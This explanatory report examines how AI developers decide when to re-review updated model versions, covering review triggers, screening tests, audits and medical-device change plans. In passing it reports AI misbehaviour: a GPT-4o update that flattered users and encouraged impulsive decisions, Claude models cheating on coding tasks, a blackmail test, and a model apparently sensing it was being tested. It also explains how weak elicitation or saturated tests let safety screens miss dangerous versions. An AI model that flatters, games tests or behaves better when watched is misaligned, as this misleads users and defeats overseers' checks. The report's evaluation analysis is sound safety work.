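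The missing document also doesn't show that OpenAI skipped its safety tests. It later published some of GPT-4.1's results. The case is mainly about disclosure. A developer can reuse part of an old review and still publish a page that names the reference model, gives the main test results and explains the decision. That would have taken OpenAI very little effort, and outsiders could then have judged whether "not a frontier model" was a good enough reason.

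### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users and agree with them too readily. It validated doubts, encouraged anger and supported impulsive decisions. OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later.

According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI later thought that, together, these changes had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. None of its release tests measured flattery specifically. The automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

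A trigger based on capability gains would have missed this at any threshold, because the harm didn't come from the model getting better at difficult tasks. A trigger based on dangerous domains would have missed it too. The Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and OpenAI had moved persuasion out of it ten days before the update.

The European rule is better on paper because it covers changes in a model's propensities. But a developer that compares models without testing for flattery has no *known* difference in flattery to report. The testers' unease might have counted as a reason to look further if anyone had written down in advance that such doubts could delay a release. OpenAI has since said it will treat behavioural problems of this kind as grounds for blocking a launch.

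Company frameworks concern catastrophes, which in OpenAI's case means harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. A flattering chatbot is a much smaller danger, but the update reached hundreds of millions of people, some of whom used ChatGPT for emotional support, and the same process could have let through a more dangerous change in behaviour. A full review might not have helped, since it might have repeated the same tests. It would have been more useful for the change in training to trigger a test of the behaviour it might affect.

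### Size, domain or calendar

A trigger based on the size of a general gain is the quickest to apply, because the developer usually has the scores already. It also adjusts to the pace of progress. If models improve twice as fast, they reach a four-point trigger twice as often, whereas a six-month schedule would allow twice as much progress between reviews. This advantage matters in practice, because METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled.

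The main weakness of a numerical trigger is measurement noise. If the trigger is a gain of four points and the measured gain has a standard error of two, a model with a true gain of two points will trigger a review about one time in six, and a model with a true gain of six will fail to trigger one equally often. A developer can miss fewer large gains by reviewing any model whose confidence interval extends well above the trigger, but this will lead to more unnecessary reviews.

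In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a general measure that would be much less noisy. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggests that companies base shared capability thresholds on perplexity, which it calls "our closest approximation of model IQ", together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gives every correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. Better models have lower perplexity. Because each token is a test of the model, a developer can measure perplexity on millions of tokens and detect much smaller differences between models than an ordinary benchmark could.

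Although perplexity is precise, it isn't a good trigger for reviewing minor versions. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published values also come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The reasoning gains come from later training, and many minor versions differ from their predecessors only in that training. Perplexity is therefore more promising for deciding when a large new training run needs stronger safeguards, which is closer to what OpenAI has in mind. OpenAI wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

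A trigger based on gains in a dangerous domain is more closely tied to harm than one based on general capability. It would have caught the jump in hacking skill between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which barely showed in the general index. But a developer using it must run at least the domain tests that take little effort on every version, regardless of the general score. If those tests have become too easy, a general gain is one of the few warnings left, as Anthropic found with Opus 4.5.

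A fixed schedule is the hardest trigger to dispute, because nobody has to decide whether a gain is significant. Scheduled reviews can also catch changes that no score for a new version would reveal, such as better tools for getting dangerous work out of an old model. But they are slow. If reviews happen every six months and a dangerous change is equally likely to arrive at any time between them, the next review will come three months later on average. By then the developer may have replaced the dangerous version or built on it.

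Because these triggers have different weaknesses, a developer gains a lot by combining them and acting on whichever comes first. Anthropic's 2025 rule did this with effective compute and a six-month limit, and the European code does it more broadly. Under either approach, a two-point gain need not count as significant, because a rise in one dangerous skill, a change in training or the passage of six months can still trigger a review.

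## Deciding how much to test

A trigger determines whether a developer has to look at a version again, but not how much testing to do. The developer can screen every version with a day or two of mostly automated tests and keep full reviews for the versions that fail.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) already has this structure. Developers who sign it run "lighter-touch" evaluations at points they define in advance, such as a date, a stage of training or a change in user access. Depending on the results, they widen or deepen the testing or start a full assessment. They don't have to repeat the parts of an earlier assessment that still apply. Developers choose the light tests themselves and decide which results are bad enough to require more testing.

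### How a screen works

A screen needs at least one unsaturated test for each capability threshold the model might approach. It also needs tests of behaviour, including any behaviour the latest training might have changed. For example, a developer that has begun to reward a model for pleasing users should test for flattery. OpenAI did not do this before its GPT-4o update.

Before running the tests, the developer sets two limits for each capability test. One is the largest acceptable rise over the reference version. The other is an alert level below the capability threshold, which catches a series of small gains. Google DeepMind's framework has "alert thresholds" of this kind, meant to warn that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next assessment. With full reviews every six months, the alert level should be at least six months' progress below the threshold, or about seven index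 points at the recent pace, and lower if the dangerous skill is rising faster than the index. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Google DeepMind at 10% for how often it runs evaluations, because the company refers to a "safety buffer" without defining it.

The developer then runs both versions under the same conditions, even if it has already published results for the old one. Anthropic gave its models impossible coding tasks and told them not to cheat. It first reported that Claude Opus 4 cheated 5% of the time, then found an error and corrected the figure to 19%. Opus 4.1 cheated 18% of the time. If Anthropic had relied on the 5% figure, the new version would have seemed more than three times as likely to cheat, when the rate had barely changed.

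If a score breaches a limit, the developer should first run more attempts on that test and pool them with the earlier ones, because in a screen of ten tests, a score will often breach its limit by chance. If the breach remains, experts in that domain examine the model, so a rise in hacking skill calls for security specialists but not virologists. A full review follows if the experts can't explain the rise, or if it brings the model near a threshold. Someone other than the person responsible for the release date should decide whether an explanation is good enough.

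Finally, the developer records the exact versions, test settings, limits, results and reasons. The European code requires developers to keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. If the reference version later turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months under the code to find another suitable reference or complete the work it skipped. It will need the record to identify which versions it cleared by comparison with the unsafe one.

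The record should include the rule itself. *Silent Revision* (2026) reports that three earlier versions of Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework were missing from the company's hosting portal. Without them, an outsider can't easily check whether a decision from the spring followed the rule in force at the time.

Customers can run their own screens. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) advises industrial plant operators to use a fixed model version and replay a set of recorded faults whenever it changes. *Recursive Governance* (2026) is stricter. It would suspend an agent after any change to the underlying model until the agent passes validation again, and would allow no exceptions in the top two risk tiers. This is practical for an organisation whose agent does one well-defined job, but an equally strict rule for the developer of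 a general model would mean a full review of every version.

### What the Opus 4.1 tests established

Anthropic's voluntary tests of Claude Opus 4.1 are a good public example of a screen. The company had published a comprehensive assessment of Opus 4 three months earlier, so it had a recent model to compare Opus 4.1 with.

| Test | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges solved | 16 of 35 | 18 of 35 |
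| Hard software problems solved | 16.6 of 42 | 18.4 of 42 |
| Creative biology | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Speeding up model training | 2.99 times | 2.84 times |
| Text-based reinforcement learning | 0.625 | 0.425 |
| Safe responses to harmful requests | 97.3% | 98.8% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.05% | 0.08% |
| Cheating on coding problems that invite it | 9% | 12% |
| Cheating in one training environment | 15% | 10% |

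These results make a large jump in dangerous ability unlikely. Opus 4.1 scored less than half the 0.9 threshold for the reinforcement learning exercise, in which a model has to train another AI system. On four of six computational biology tasks, it clearly couldn't do the task, by a standard Anthropic's outside partners had helped set. It came closer to the threshold on the hard software problems, which was 21 of the 42, and two more upgrades with the same gain would have passed it.

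The tests were much less able to rule out a moderate gain. Anthropic gives an error of ±0.09 for each creative biology score. If those are independent 95% intervals, the true difference could be anything from a loss of 0.12 to a gain of 0.14. The hacking score also obscures changes in reliability, because one success in 30 attempts counted as solving a challenge. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would solve a challenge about 96% of the time, so a model five times as reliable would get almost the same score. If the fall from 0.625 to 0.425 on the reinforcement learning test was ordinary fluctuation, as Anthropic believes, similar fluctuation could easily hide a real gain of the same size.

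The evidence on misuse is more convincing because separate tests gave consistent results. Unsafe responses to harmful requests fell from 2.7% to 1.2%, well outside the margins of error, and cooperation with egregious misuse fell by 25%. The model also refused very few harmless requests, so it hadn't simply become more cautious overall. The reward-hacking results were mixed, so Anthropic's mild warning about them was fair.

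These behavioural tests had limits too. Anthropic designed its alignment assessment to find large, unexpected shifts and tested harmful requests only in English. It ran a blackmail test on versions from training that were "extremely similar, but not identical" to the released models. Opus 4.1 also seemed slightly more likely to suspect it was being tested, which could make its behaviour look better than it was.

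The screen provided no direct evidence about what people could do with the new model. Anthropic ran no uplift trials or expert red-teaming and arranged no new government tests before release. It also skipped its survey of how staff used the model. It inferred that Opus 4.1 would probably help people about as much as Opus 4 because the two models performed similarly.

That inference was good enough for this release, largely because Opus 4.1 had the same strengthened safeguards that Anthropic had given Opus 4 as a precaution. The tests only had to show that the model was well short of the next level. The same scores would be much less reassuring for a model that lacked those safeguards and was just below the level requiring them.

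The screen had no stated limit on change. Anthropic had thresholds for several tests and a general rule based on effective compute, but its addendum doesn't say how large a rise on a particular test would have led to a full review. The addendum concludes that no evaluation showed "dramatic improvements". Solving two more hacking challenges is clearly not dramatic, but if the model had solved eight more, staff would have had to decide whether that was dramatic after seeing the result.

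### Agreeing on changes in advance

American medical device law lets a manufacturer settle such questions beforehand. In 2022, Congress added a provision for predetermined change control plans. A manufacturer applying to sell a device can submit a plan describing the changes it expects to make later and how it will test them. If FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

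FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) divides a plan into three parts. The manufacturer describes a limited number of specific changes, explains how it will develop and test them, including the pass marks, and assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

One of FDA's examples is software that highlights possible cancers in images taken with the help of a drug. The plan allows the manufacturer to make detection faster as long as accuracy doesn't fall below a set level. A retrained version is 20% faster and statistically equivalent in performance, so the manufacturer documents the change and goes ahead. It then wants to sell a version for use with a different dose of the drug. The plan doesn't cover dosing, and the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, so this version needs a new submission.

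FDA also guards against drift by requiring a later manufacturer that names this software as its predicate to compare its device with the version FDA originally authorised, as it was before any changes under the plan.

Most manufacturers of AI-enabled devices don't use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). Patryk Dabek and colleagues, whose research covers 2023 to 2025, call this a missed opportunity, according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. FDA didn't finish its guidance until December 2024, which may explain some of the low use. Manufacturers may also find it hard to predict in enough detail what they will want to change.

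A similar plan for a language model could look like this. The limits are only illustrations.

| Part of the plan | Imaging software | Language model (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted change | Retraining for faster detection | A stated amount of further training on coding and following instructions |
| Limits | Accuracy stays above a set level | Dangerous skills stay below their alert levels, and misuse and reward hacking rise by no more than two percentage points |
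| Testing | Data and statistical methods chosen in advance | Named tests, with the harness, number of attempts and elicitation effort chosen in advance |
| Reference version | The device before any of the changes | The last fully reviewed model, for up to six months |
| Outside the plan | A different drug dose | New tools, weaker filters, wider access or a new base model |

Under such a plan, a two-point gain in general capability would not require a full review if the new version came from permitted training and stayed within every limit. A regulator or other outside body could approve the limits once instead of judging each release. If the developer approved its own plan, it could set limits so loose that no version would breach them.

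Training a model to do one thing better also changes how it does other things, which is the harder problem. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) measures how far these changes spread. In its method, a developer declares before training which kinds of input an update should affect, such as medical questions, and publishes a digital fingerprint of the declaration so that it can't change the declaration later. After training, the developer gives the old and new versions of the model the same inputs and counts how often their decisions differ outside the declared area. The paper calls this rate "leakage".

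One study trained updates for models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and tested them mainly on 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains. When the updates trained a model on a subject or a new policy, using a common method that takes little compute, only about 7% to 36% of the changed decisions were inside the update's declared area. Average scores did not reflect much of this. After one medical update, accuracy on other subjects rose by 1.1 points, but almost 10% of answers on those subjects had changed.

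Training the new version to also reproduce the old one's decisions on a broad set of ordinary prompts reduced leakage considerably. A few hundred to a few thousand unlabelled examples were then enough to show that an update had changed no more than 5% of decisions outside its declared area. On one of two models, this training also removed part of a small medical improvement.

The method doesn't yet work for open-ended conversation. Processing the same requests in different batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of an unchanged model's responses, so the noise was too great to certify any update. Even a low rate of leakage wouldn't prove safety, because the few changed answers might include the dangerous ones.

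For a general capability gain, the declared area would have to include nearly everything, so almost no change would count as leakage and the declaration would be useless. A plan for general models should therefore limit what the new version can do in dangerous domains and how it behaves, regardless of which areas the training affects. Declared areas are more promising for narrow updates, such as correcting a model's answers about tax law.

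### A worked screening example

The following example is hypothetical. A developer produces 20 versions a year, of which two have changed dangerously. Its screen has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of dangerous versions, and a specificity of 80%, meaning that it clears 80% of harmless ones. The average number of versions sent to full review each year is

2 × 0.90 + 18 × 0.20 = 1.8 + 3.6 = 5.4

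and the screen misses 0.2 dangerous versions a year, or one every five years. The developer avoids almost three quarters of the full reviews. Among the 14.6 versions it clears, about 1.4% are dangerous, compared with 10% of all versions.

A full review can also miss dangerous changes. If it catches only half of them, reviewing all 20 versions would catch one a year, and using the screen first would catch 0.9. The developer could make up the difference if fewer reviews let experts do each one slightly better.

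All of this depends on the screen's sensitivity. Suppose that one of the two dangerous changes is in hacking and the other is in biology, and that the hacking test becomes saturated, so its score can't rise and it can no longer raise an alarm. The screen still catches 90% of dangerous changes in biology, but it catches those in hacking only when another test raises a false alarm, say 10% of the time. Average sensitivity falls to 50%. False alarms also become rarer, because the hacking test no longer produces any.

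Weak elicitation can also make a screen miss dangerous versions. Suppose the screen flags any version that scores above 60% on a test, and scores have a standard error of six points. With good elicitation, a dangerous version would score 68% on average and a harmless one 55%, so the screen would flag about 91% of dangerous versions and 20% of harmless ones. If poor prompts or too few attempts lower both averages by eight points, the screen would flag only about 50% of dangerous versions and 1.5% of harmless ones.

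| Condition of the screen | Sensitivity | Specificity | Full reviews a year | Dangerous versions missed a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working as planned | 90% | 80% | 5.4 | 0.2 |
| Hacking test saturated | 50% | 90% | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Weak elicitation | 50% | 98.5% | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Both failures make the screen miss five times as many dangerous versions and trigger fewer full reviews. A manager who looked only at the workload would think the screen had improved.

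Lighter-touch evaluations are particularly vulnerable to weak elicitation. For a full assessment, the European code requires developers to match the elicitation skills of likely attackers and give testers access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. It also treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Lighter-touch evaluations are quick because they don't have to meet any of these standards, but a developer should at least measure how much the shortcuts lower the scores.

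### How to tell when a screen is failing

Saturation is fairly easy to notice if someone looks at the old version's results before testing the new one. If the old version solves 34 of 35 challenges, the test needs replacing, whatever the new version scores. A subtler sign is a dangerous-domain score that stays flat over several releases while results on related, harder tasks keep rising.

A long run without alarms should also make a reviewer suspect the screen. In the example, a working screen would have only about a 1.3% chance (0.8⁹ × 0.1) of raising no alarm on ten versions, one of them dangerous. With weak elicitation, the chance would be about 44%. Six months of clean results would be better evidence of a broken screen than of unusually safe models, if the developer had estimated the false-alarm rate properly at the start.

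The developer can check sensitivity more directly by running the screen on a model that should fail it. This could be a stronger model that has already reached the alert level, or a copy of the current one with extra training in the dangerous skill. If that model passes, the developer should stop relying on the screen. A second team can check elicitation by spending another week trying to raise the score on the same test. Testers should also read some of the failed attempts, because a broken tool or a refusal can look like a lack of ability.

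None of these checks would reveal a danger that the screen doesn't test for, so the developer also needs full reviews that don't depend on the screen's results. Reviewing the latest version every six months would catch some of what the screen missed, though on average three months late. It would also provide a fresh reference for later comparisons.

Random audits can shorten that delay for some versions. The developer randomly selects a few of the versions that the screen has cleared and gives them a full review. But an audit that finds nothing isn't very reassuring. When the hacking test is saturated, the screen clears 17.2 versions a year, one of which is dangerous. Two audits a year would then find a dangerous version only about once in nine years, even if the full review never missed anything.

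Audits are more useful for measuring how well the screen works. In each audit, reviewers can repeat the screen's tests with much better elicitation and compare the scores. The eight-point shortfall in the example affects harmless versions too, so a few audits would probably reveal it long before they found a dangerous version. Expert testers can also look for behaviour that no automated test covers and add a test for anything they find.

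Two scheduled reviews and two audits a year raise the total in the example from 5.4 full reviews to 9.4, still fewer than half of the 20 versions. Someone outside the release team should randomly choose which versions to audit, and only after the team has recorded its decision to clear them, so that nobody can prepare one version more carefully than the rest.
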